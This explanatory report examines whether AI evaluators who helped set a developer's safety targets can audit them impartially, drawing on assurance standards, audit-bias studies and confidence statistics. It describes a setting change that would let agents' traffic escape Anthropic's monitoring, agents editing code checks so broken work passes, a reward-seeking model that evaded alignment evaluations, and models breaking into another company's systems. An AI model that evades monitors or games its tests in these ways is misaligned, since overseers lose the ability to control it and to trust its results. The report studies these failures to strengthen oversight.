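# Independence of evaluators who helped set the targets of the AI systems they audit

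## What makes an evaluator independent?

Companies that build advanced AI systems (developers) now ask outside organisations to check their work. An evaluator is any person or organisation that tests or reviews an AI system or its developer. Evaluators may measure what a model can do, probe the developer's safeguards, or judge whether the developer has kept a public commitment. They also advise developers by commenting on safety policies, proposing thresholds and designing tests. An evaluator is independent when neither the developer nor the evaluator's own earlier involvement biases its judgement. This is difficult when the same organisation both advises a developer and judges it.

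Suppose a developer plans to let AI agents edit its code and wants a second AI system, a monitor, to watch them for sabotage. It asks an evaluator for a performance target, and the evaluator suggests that the monitor should miss no more than one harmful action in a hundred. The developer puts that figure in its safety framework (its published policy on risk thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers) and, six months later, hires the same evaluator to certify that the monitor meets it. The evaluator tests honestly, correctly calculates a miss rate of 0.8%, and certifies the monitor. But anyone deciding whether to trust the agents also needs to know whether one in a hundred was a sensible limit, and the evaluator would be judging its own suggestion if it answered that question.

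### The assurance engagement

Accountants have terms for this kind of work. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, defines an assurance engagement as a job in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that will raise other people's confidence in something. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, describes the three parties involved. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, here the evaluator, examines it. An evaluator becomes an auditor when it judges something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others rely on. The users, such as customers, insurers, regulators and the public, rely on that conclusion.

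Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner. In AI, the developer usually does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the companies with the most capable models choose and pay for their own evaluators. The client is therefore the party being examined, and the people who most need the verdict have no contract with the evaluator.

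If the evaluator had tested the monitor and told only the developer's engineers how to improve it, no outsider would rely on the result, so the work would count as consulting, which the standard doesn't cover. The evaluator in the example did consulting work before doing assurance work.

The thing judged, here the monitor's performance, is also separate from the criteria. The criteria are the benchmarks the auditor measures it against, which include the one-in-a-hundred figure and the definitions and tests that give it meaning. Under ISAE 3000 an auditor cannot simply accept the client's criteria. It must decide whether they are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must be able to see them. A miss rate may be incomplete if a single miss could be catastrophic, or if nobody reads the monitor's alerts until the next morning. A figure that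 the developer chose because its monitor already met it would not be neutral. An auditor who discovers midway that the criteria are unsuitable, even if it proposed the figure itself, must consider withdrawing, and if it stays, must qualify its conclusion, reject the claim or decline to conclude.

The form of the engagement matters too. In an attestation engagement, someone else, often the responsible party, does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. An evaluator does something similar when it reviews a developer's risk report (the developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose). In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, much as an evaluator does when it runs its own tests. An auditor can also offer "reasonable" assurance, which is a positive opinion based on extensive evidence, or "limited" assurance, which is roughly a report of whether anything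 came up that suggests a material error.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2024), the ethics code behind most national accounting rules, defines the first as a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of facts so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the facts.

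An evaluator can have independence of mind without appearing independent, or the reverse. The evaluator in the example may be fully able to announce that its own figure was too lax, but it still doesn't appear independent. Another evaluator may have no visible ties to the developer but privately hope for a job there. IESBA requires both kinds of independence because users of a report can inspect only appearances.

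IESBA sorts the things that endanger independence into five threats, and the small world of AI evaluation supplies an example of each.

- A *self-interest* threat is the risk that money or some other stake will sway the auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations cordial, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Otherwise it takes no payment from AI companies.
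- A *self-review* threat is the risk that an auditor will not properly appraise an earlier judgement of its own, or of a colleague, on which the new conclusion depends. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously, publish recommendations, and test whether fixes hold up. Some of those fixes will be the evaluators' own ideas.
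- An *advocacy* threat is the risk that an auditor will promote a client's position so far that it loses its objectivity. The consulting firm Accenture is to supply evaluators who work inside Anthropic, and NPR reported that it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote companies' adoption of Anthropic's tools.
- A *familiarity* threat is the risk that a long or close relationship will make an auditor too sympathetic. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.
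- An *intimidation* threat is the risk that pressure, real or perceived, will deter an auditor from acting objectively. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe those models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

One arrangement can threaten an evaluator's independence in several ways. Accenture's other business with Anthropic, for example, gives it both a financial and a promotional stake. None of these examples is evidence that an evaluator softened a finding. The facts about METR come from its own disclosures, which counts in its favour, because an evaluator that disclosed nothing would appear to have fewer conflicts but deserve less trust.

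Evaluators probably can't avoid every tie to the companies they audit. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. Independence also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, because an independent evaluator may still have too little time to find out much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although 20 or more are often necessary according to AEF-1, the evaluators' own industry standard.

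### First, second and third parties

"Third-party" describes an evaluator's relationship to the system, though people in the field often use it to mean "independent". In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. A second party has a stake in using the system, like a hospital that tests a diagnostic model before buying it. A third party neither makes nor uses the system.

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that in first-party evaluation, developers have better access to the relevant material, and that internal methods were more mature than external ones at the time. But it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since those who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving.

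How much independence "third-party" implies depends on the definition. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets a higher bar, attributing part of the value of third-party evaluation to its freedom from "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. Many evaluators would meet the first standard but not the second, because developers typically grant access to nonpublic information through bespoke contracts (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

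Neither definition rules out the evaluator who proposed the monitoring figure, since it is outside the company and might even work for free. But it is about as independent as the developer in judging whether that figure is right.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

What the evaluator examines also matters. Most third-party work so far has tested a version of a model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send prompts and receive replies. These tests can show what the model is able to do, but they show little about how the developer supervises it, who can switch the supervision off, or what happens after an alert.

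Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting could let an agent's traffic escape it entirely. Prompting the model from outside would not have revealed this flaw.

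Brundage and colleagues build this into their definition of frontier AI auditing. Auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to nonpublic information. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Some audits go to the other extreme and look mainly at management: ISO/IEC (2025), the joint imprint of two international standards bodies, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. (The words are unsettled here. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for checks on outcomes and use "assurance" for work that covers process too, whereas accountants use "assurance" for the confidence that an auditor's conclusion provides.)

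An evaluator's independence depends on what it is judging. An evaluator that advised a developer on monitoring its agents has a self-review problem if it then audits that monitoring. It has much less of one if it tests how much the model knows about viruses, although money or friendship could still bias its judgment.

### What counts as a target

A target is the result a system or project is meant to reach, and AI systems have at least four kinds.

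A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer promises extra precautions. A safeguard standard specifies what those precautions must achieve, for instance that only a named team can copy the model's underlying files. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, companies' frameworks typically assess capabilities first and then precautions, and outside evaluators can confirm the company's claims at either stage. Conclusions from one stage do not transfer to the other. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, safeguards, and how much AI access improves human performance. It adds that none of these tests directly measures biological risk.

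A maximum failure rate hides more choices than any other kind of target, though it looks the most objective. In the monitor example, if each staged attack is an independent trial, a monitor that truly misses 3% of attacks would pass the rule "pass if the monitor misses at most 1 attack in 100" about one time in five. A stricter rule would require no misses in 299 attacks, the shortest clean run that rules out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The 3% monitor would then pass about once in 9,000 tries, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.8%, which meets the target, would fail nine times in ten. The published target is 1% under both rules, so whoever chooses the rule largely determines which monitors pass.

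The remaining kind is a claim in a risk report, such as "our internal agents are unlikely to evade monitoring". The auditor checks whether the developer's claim is true, which NTIA lists among the things an audit should cover. The claim itself is the criterion, but a word like "unlikely" is too vague to test. An auditor who decides that it means "less than 5%" has helped to write the target, perhaps without noticing.

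### How far an evaluator can shape a target

Involvement of this sort comes in degrees, which the monitoring example can illustrate.

| What the evaluator does | In the monitoring example | What it would later have to judge of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft | Warns that "strong monitoring" is too vague to test | Little, since the developer still picks the figure |
| Recommends a figure | Suggests one miss in a hundred | Whether that figure is strict enough |
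| Writes the threshold | Drafts the clause, defines a "miss" and sets the pass rule | The figure, the definitions and the rule |
| Builds the test | Supplies the staged attacks | Whether those attacks resemble real ones |
| Helps to build the safeguard | Tunes the monitor | The thing judged, as well as the criteria |

ICAEW's guidance on readiness reviews suggests roughly where to draw the line. In these reviews, a practitioner does some testing and gives advice before the formal engagement. The practitioner may challenge and critique drafts but should take care not to start preparing them, and should not design or implement controls. This guidance permits the work in the top row of the table and rules out the work in the bottom row.

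AI specialists disagree about the rows in between. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria, because an auditor who can only validate a company's preselected approach is limited by what the company selected. Kalkar and colleagues take as a principle that "Those who set rules do not apply them." Under their proposal, lawmakers decide which risks need independent evaluation, standards bodies decide what evaluators test against, and the evaluators only evaluate. Both proposals would stop a developer from choosing the criteria it is judged by. The second divides the roles more clearly, but Kalkar and colleagues note that several of the supporting bodies it depends on, including the one that would oversee evaluators, do not yet exist or have no mandate for the work. Until those bodies are in place, either the developer or the evaluator will write most of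 the criteria.

Brundage and colleagues' case seems stronger for measurement than for setting the threshold. Staging a realistic attack on a monitor is a technical problem, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer weak attacks. But skill at staging attacks does not qualify anyone to decide how many successful attacks the public should tolerate, which is not a technical question.

An evaluator can protect an audit by writing the test itself. SecureBio writes its own biological evaluations, keeps some tasks private, withholds the solutions to others, and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions. A developer could more easily game a test it had written or seen in full. Writing the test becomes a problem if the test is flawed, because SecureBio would then have to find the fault in its own work.

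How much an evaluator has shaped a target also depends on the developer's part in the decision. An evaluator may offer three figures, with the case for each, and leave the developer to choose one and publish its reasons. That evaluator has less of its own judgement at stake than one that offered a single figure, which the developer copied into its framework because it trusted the evaluator's reputation.

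## How can helping to set a target bias the later audit?

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to write software with little supervision, but worries that the agent will cheat, for instance by editing the automatic checks on its code so that broken code seems to work. An evaluator recommends a target: the agent should cheat in under 5% of runs on a 200-task test the evaluator wrote. The developer adopts the target and, a few months later, hires the same evaluator as its auditor. The evaluator runs each task once, finds that the agent cheated in 6 of the 200 runs (3%), and reports a pass. The figures in this example, and the probabilities that follow from them, are illustrative.

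### Three claims in one verdict

A customer who reads the word "pass" might take it to support any of three claims:

1. The measurement is correct: the agent cheated in 6 of the 200 runs.
2. The agent met the target: 6 in 200 counts as "under 5%".
3. The target was the right one: an agent that meets it is safe enough for the work it will do.

The customer probably cares most about whether the target was right, but an auditor can support the other two claims without having a view on that. Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluators only to evaluate, would limit the auditor to those two claims. Its findings would apply only within a stated boundary, and it would record what it left out. Brundage and colleagues, whose auditors could also define criteria, want auditors to go further. Some reviewers already split their conclusions. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*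 (2026) separately assesses whether Anthropic's information was adequate and whether its analysis was rigorous.

Prior advice biases the measurement least. Recommending 5% gave the evaluator no influence over what the agent did in those 200 runs, and anyone with the transcripts could recount them. The count can still depend on judgement, though. Suppose that in four other runs the agent copied the expected answer straight into its code and then admitted this in its notes. If those runs count as cheating, the total is 10, which is exactly 5% and so no longer under the target. The evaluator wrote the definition of cheating, so it will probably rely on what it meant when deciding whether to count them. A sceptic could read the four transcripts in an afternoon and challenge that decision.

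Buck, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between generating facts about a system and analysing evidence about its risks. Buck suspects that the two need different skills and isn't convinced that any one organisation should do both. An evaluator that recommended the 5% figure is still a fairly good source of facts about the agent, but a worse source of analysis of what those facts mean.

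The claim that the agent met the target is less certain, because 200 runs are only a sample. An agent whose true cheating rate is 6% will sometimes cheat in only six of them. For that count, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of compatible true rates, runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The agent passes if the rule compares the observed 3% with the 5% target, but fails if the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 5%.

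| Pass rule | Most cheating runs allowed | Verdict on 6 runs | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate under 5% | 9 | Pass | 92% | 10% |
| Upper bound under 5% | 3 | Fail | 15% | Under 0.1% |

As with the one-in-a-hundred target for the monitor, the choice of rule determines the verdict, and both rules are defensible. The problem arises if the target is written only as "under 5%" and the evaluator picks the rule after seeing the result. It may sincerely remember having meant the point estimate. An auditor that had no part in writing the target would have to ask what the phrase meant, which would expose the ambiguity.

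Recounting the cheating runs can't settle whether the target was right. Whether an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs is fit to write software unsupervised depends on how much harm one act of cheating can do, whether the 200 tasks resemble the agent's real work, and whether the definition of cheating covers the behaviour people should worry about. The evaluator judged all of this when it wrote the target, so in the audit it would be reviewing its own judgements. It also has little to check them against. Brundage and colleagues note that there is not yet a sufficiently detailed and universally accepted set of audit criteria for frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence is especially hard to reach when it rests on judgements about uncertain future outcomes. Whether an agent is safe enough for the work it will do is a judgement of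 that kind.

### How the bias gets in

Most obviously, an evaluator may be reluctant to find fault with its own advice, an effect accounting researchers have tried to measure. If the evaluator now concludes that 5% was too lax, it must tell the developer, which has relied on that target for months, that the recommendation was bad. Even an honest evaluator may avoid this, because its original reasons for choosing 5% will probably persuade it again. Or it may never reopen the question, because the target feels settled and the developer is paying for the count.

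Bias can also arise without any reluctance, because an evaluator that overlooked a risk when it wrote the target will probably overlook it again in the audit. Suppose a second evaluator writes its own 200 tasks. Some leave an answer file within the agent's reach, and others give the agent a chance to report tests that it never ran. The second evaluator counts 18 cheating runs, or 9%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 5.8% to 13.8%. If the two evaluators' tests were equally tempting, chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in fifty. Most likely both evaluators counted correctly, and the first one never thought to look for these kinds of cheating.

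The first evaluator's test may still be good. The second evaluator may have planted temptations that the agent would never meet at work, in which case 9% overstates the problem. Somebody has to judge which set of tasks is more realistic, and the author of one set is badly placed to do it.

Omissions like this happen in real assessments, and it often takes someone else to notice them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, criticises the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. Tests can have gaps too. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that sought rewards in unwanted ways. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to take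 part in a simulated cyberattack. The developer had framed the question in both cases, but an evaluator that frames it for a developer takes on the same weakness.

The evaluator may also have chosen the threshold because the developer could meet it. Advisers often see early results. Suppose the agent was cheating in about 4% of trial runs when the evaluator gave its advice. A target of 1% would have halted the project, and the developer might have ignored it, so the evaluator proposed a more realistic one. An agent with a true rate of 4% passes the point-estimate rule about seven times in ten, and raising the target to 6% would increase that to about nine in ten. Feasible targets are defensible because developers tend to abandon impossible ones, but a target fitted to the agent mostly reflects how the agent already behaves. Charnock and colleagues also warn that when developers decide for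 themselves whether to hold a review, they may be more willing to do so when they expect good results. A developer that already meets its target therefore has good reason to invite an audit.

Evaluators can also become attached to a method they invented. The evaluator may have published its 200-task test, used it on other companies' agents and built a reputation on it. Admitting that the test misses common forms of cheating would then cast doubt on all those earlier verdicts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, raises a similar concern about companies that supply AI developers with data and also rank their models in private tests. It argues that the preferences of a company's expert annotators will favour models trained on that company's data, on top of any bias from the business relationship. The post doesn't measure this effect,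 but its argument would also apply to advice. If the developer trains its agent to avoid everything on the evaluator's list of cheating behaviours, the agent will do well on the evaluator's test but may be no more honest elsewhere.

Finally, the hope of further work can bias an audit. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Brundage and colleagues add that a fixed fee doesn't remove the incentive, because an auditor may still believe that future contracts, or continued access to models, depend on a good result. How much this matters varies between organisations. In a reply under the LessWrong post, Buck wrote that being blackballed by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood, which doesn't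 depend much on official relationships with them.

The hope of being rehired can bias any auditor, including one that never gave advice. Advising can add to this bias, because an evaluator that fails a client against a target it helped set may look like a poor adviser to the next client. But an evaluator that also sells help with fixing agents could gain from finding a lot to fix. This mechanism therefore makes a verdict less reliable but not always more lenient, whereas the other four nearly always favour a pass.

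### How much a pass tells an outsider

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how leniency harms the people who rely on the verdict. Let "safe" mean that the agent is actually fit for its intended work.

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(pass | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe)]

Suppose that before any audit, a customer is 80% confident that an agent is safe, and that 95% of safe agents pass. Out of 1,000 such agents, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass. The other 200 are unsafe, and how many of them also pass depends on the auditor.

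| Share of unsafe agents that pass | Unsafe agents among the passes | Confidence that an agent which passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 95% |
| 50% | 100 | 88% |
| 95% | 190 | 80% |

Suppose a customer thinks an agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the auditor passes one in five unsafe agents, a pass lowers that estimate to 5%. If the auditor passes half of them, a pass lowers it only to about 12%. If the auditor passes unsafe agents as often as safe ones, a pass doesn't change the estimate.

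The published report would look the same in all three cases. The customer would see 6 cheating runs out of 200, a confidence interval and a pass, and couldn't tell from these which row applies. The customer needs to know how often the auditor would pass an unsafe agent. Outsiders can rarely measure this for a real auditor, so they have to guess from what they know of its competence and commitments.

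A customer should be more alarmed when an evaluator fails an agent against a target it helped set than when an outside evaluator does, because a lenient auditor's failures are more likely to be deserved. Suppose a lenient auditor passes 99% of 800 safe agents and 50% of 200 unsafe ones. It fails 8 safe agents and 100 unsafe ones, so about 93% of its failures are deserved. The stricter auditor in the top row fails 40 safe agents and 160 unsafe ones, so 80% of its failures are deserved.

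### Shared blind spots

If a second auditor is as good as the one in the top row and makes its mistakes independently, it catches most of the unsafe agents the first one missed. Of the 1,000 agents, 722 safe ones and only 8 unsafe ones pass both audits, so an agent that passes both is about 99% likely to be safe.

Now suppose that the second auditor uses the first one's definition of cheating, or trained under the same people, and so has most of the same blind spots. Of the 40 unsafe agents that passed the first audit, perhaps 80% pass the second. That leaves 32 unsafe agents among the 754 that passed both, so confidence that such an agent is safe is about 96%, one percentage point higher than after the first audit alone. If every unsafe agent that passed the first audit would also pass the second, the second audit adds nothing.

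Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for decades. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, modelled a safety argument whose assumption has a 10% chance of being false and whose evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. They assumed pessimistically that the system is unsafe whenever the assumption is false, which gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% confidence. They then added a second argument of equal strength that rests on a different assumption. Confidence rises to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false, and to 89.1% if the chance is 1%. It stays at 81% if the two assumptions are always false together.

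Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent, because finding that one is false suggests that the experts don't understand the problem well in general. They cite a finding that physicists worldwide were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their estimates of physical constants, even though they checked one another's work. Evaluators of AI agents form a much smaller and younger community.

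In the same model, a bigger test wouldn't solve the problem in the example. Suppose the evaluator runs 2,000 tasks of the same kind and finds 60 cheating runs. The rate is still 3%, the Wilson interval narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%, and the agent now passes under either rule. But the extra tasks only reduce the doubt that comes from the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the test leaves out the cheating that matters, no number of similar tasks can raise confidence above 90%.

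A different kind of evidence helps more. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's cases, a statistical test gives 81% confidence, a mathematical proof gives 90%, and the two together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. For the agent, a search through records of its real work might serve as the second kind of evidence, though it would be far less conclusive than a proof. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found in a more detailed model that adding a proof could reduce the doubt left by testing to a third of its original level. They also warned that both arguments may depend on the same specification (the statement of what the system should do). People who doubt the specification should probably also doubt the standard for judging the test results. For the agent, the definition of cheating corresponds to the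 specification, so a second evaluator who borrows that definition inherits any errors in it.

Littlewood and Wright also found that, in their model, a second argument that entirely supports the first can sometimes lower overall confidence. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. Overlap between arguments is still central in more recent work. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are.

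### The case for letting the adviser audit

There is also a serious case for using the adviser as the auditor. The Bayesian calculation treats an unsafe agent passed through ignorance the same as one passed through bias. Suppose the adviser, having written the target, would pass only 20% of unsafe agents because it knows how they tend to cheat, while an independent newcomer would pass 50% because it doesn't know where to look. An agent that passed the adviser's audit would then have a 95% chance of being safe, compared with 88% for one that passed the newcomer's.

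Newcomers face obstacles. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that interpreting a test result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed, and that much of the relevant expertise and data is in the private sector. Some methods of drawing out a model's abilities also require repeated work on that model, so the people who develop these methods may need as much access as those who later run the test. Evaluators can also need context during the assessment. When METR and Redwood investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which the company's models had broken into another company's systems, they had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and request a fuller set of transcripts. According to Charnock and colleagues, a visit planned for two days took six.

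Early advice can also make the system safer, which matters more than any certificate. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK and US governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Suppose the evaluator's advice raises the share of safe agents from 80% to 90%. Even if the evaluator then audits leniently and passes half of the unsafe agents, an agent that passes is about 94% likely to be safe, compared with 95% under a strict auditor who gave no advice. If developers couldn't take advice from evaluators, they would set their targets alone, with an even stronger incentive to choose easy ones.

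Charnock and colleagues think it would probably be "impractical and undesirable" to exclude everyone with prior connections to a developer, because so few people have the expertise. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that, because many experts own equity in AI companies, excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

Developers can benefit from early advice without the adviser also doing the audit. With the better advice and a separate auditor that passes only 20% of unsafe agents, confidence that an agent is safe after a pass would be about 98%. However, commenting on a draft can be hard to separate from reviewing the final version. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's automated-research argument, and the second allowed for changes that it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer that works this way may be judging a text that its own comments helped to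 improve, which puts it in a slightly awkward position even though the text benefits.

An evaluator can understand a system without having written its target, which weakens the argument from knowledge. The METR employee who found the hole in Anthropic's monitoring hadn't built that monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and the employee needed access to gain that knowledge. An adviser's knowledge of its own test is harder to replace, though the adviser could hand over its notes and answer a successor's questions.

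The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. A rule that only stops evaluators from judging targets they wrote would exclude far fewer people than a ban on everyone with a past connection. But in a narrow speciality, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, only a few organisations may be competent to do the work, and the developer may already have consulted all of them. The choice could then be between an audit by an adviser and no competent audit. On the illustrative figures, even the lenient adviser's pass raises a customer's confidence from 80% to 88%, which is useful as long as the customer doesn't mistake it for 95%.

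## What does the evidence show about auditors who judge their own advice?

Nearly all the evidence on how lenient advisers become when they audit their own advice comes from accounting. People who cite it often conflate three influences on an auditor: it may have advised on the thing it now judges, the client may pay it well for the audit or for other work, and the client may have chosen it and be free to drop it the next year. An AI evaluator that recommends a target and then takes the audit usually faces all three, but a study of one is weak evidence about the others. For example, evidence that generous fees make auditors lenient doesn't show that giving advice does, and a reform that fixes payment may do nothing about the influence of advice.

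### Auditors who review controls they helped to design

The most direct tests used internal auditors, who work for the company they audit. They often advise colleagues on a control (a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as requiring two signatures on a payment) and later test whether it works. Plumlee (1985), in *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*, studied how memory and bias affect auditors who do both. Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker (2025), in *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships*, a review of 77 studies of internal audit, report that auditors who had advised on the design of controls later misjudged how well those controls worked. They describe this as escalation of commitment, the tendency to stand by one's earlier decisions.

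Church and Schneider (1992), in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, tested for the same effect and found that internal auditors who had helped design a control system kept their objectivity. This null result doesn't disprove Plumlee's finding, because experiments on working professionals tend to be small and can easily miss a modest bias. But it does mean the effect isn't large enough to appear in every study.

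de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011), in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, sent a scenario to all 300 certified internal auditors in Australia and received 117 replies. Tim, the chief internal auditor of a fictional construction company, learns that a risk procedure has broken down. The breakdown is serious, but the outside auditors are unlikely to discover it. Company policy requires Tim to report it to the audit committee (the board members who oversee auditing), though he could quietly fix it instead. In one version he had championed the risk system, told the risk officer which types of procedure to adopt, and insisted on some of the cheaper ones. In the other he had only evaluated and reported on the company's risks.

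Respondents rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 to 9. The average was 5.17 when he had been heavily involved and 7.19 when he hadn't, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. A stronger audit committee made no significant difference.

These are expectations about a fictional colleague, Tim. De Zwaan and colleagues asked what Tim would do because people answer sensitive questions more honestly about someone else, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether involvement actually impairs objectivity. The scenario also gave Tim another reason to keep quiet, because the breakdown could count against everyone involved when the company assessed their performance.

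The less involved Tim had also given advice. His evaluation of a risk assessment tool had helped the risk manager identify which procedures to adopt, but the managers made the final choice. The experiment therefore compares an auditor who advised with one who, in effect, decided. In the monitoring example, this is roughly the difference between an evaluator that comments on the developer's options and one that writes the threshold. Nkansa and colleagues cite a consistent result from a 2024 study by Nair and co-authors, in which keeping internal auditors to an advisory role did not impair their objectivity.

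The study in *Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments* (Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar, 2018) comes closest to the situation of an AI evaluator who gave advice. Internal auditors read a case in which a company's financial controls had a known flaw, and judged whether it was a material weakness (a flaw serious enough that a significant error could slip through). Auditors in the consulting condition were less likely than others to call it a material weakness, but only when the flaw was directly related to the consulting.

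Gramling and colleagues call this "some evidence" and warn that their samples were small and that a fairly high share of participants failed the checks on whether they had taken in the set-up. Small samples also make it harder to establish a difference that appears in one condition but not in another. Still, the pattern fits the self-review explanation, because auditors who had simply grown fond of their colleagues would probably have gone easy on both flaws.

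So advice probably does make auditors more lenient about the thing they advised on, though these experiments don't reveal how much more.

### Taking a client's side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) investigated whether someone who has taken a side can then judge impartially. People often cite it in arguments about self-review, but it mostly tests the effect of loyalty to a client.

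In their first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Auditors who had to work out their own valuation before judging the company's were no less affected.

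The difference was statistically significant but not huge, and several features of the study may have reduced it. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had just come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and some worried that its fate reflected badly on them. They were suspicious enough to reject nearly three-quarters of the accounting they saw. Finally, they had only read a sentence about whom they were working for and had not really been hired.

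The other two experiments used members of the public, 112 in each, with real money at stake. Participants worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents read about a company that was for sale, reviewed their client's valuation, and told the client what price to pay or accept. The experimenters then asked each agent for a private estimate of the company's value, as impartial as possible. Agents won a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on.

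In the first of these two experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could win further business from the client. Pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their client. But the prospect of further business changed what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those agents endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. Most of the changes they suggested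 moved the valuation further in the client's favour.

The last experiment kept pay constant and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them about home towns and hobbies. This made no significant difference either. Sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). The agents were also overconfident, since 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' estimate, but only 25% were.

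Every agent had, in a sense, given advice before judging, and no comparison group took a side without advising anyone. So the gap could come from having recommended a price, from having looked at the deal from the client's point of view, or from both.

Professional training may matter here. *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity during the performance of non-audit services* reports two later experiments in which auditors consulted on an acquisition and then judged how likely it was that the company's stock had become obsolete, which would lower the company's value. External auditors gave much the same answer whether they were consulting for the buyer or the seller. Internal auditors thought obsolescence was more likely when consulting for the buyer, who gains from a lower price. The reforms that followed the accounting scandals may explain this difference, but it may also have existed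 before them.

### What company records show

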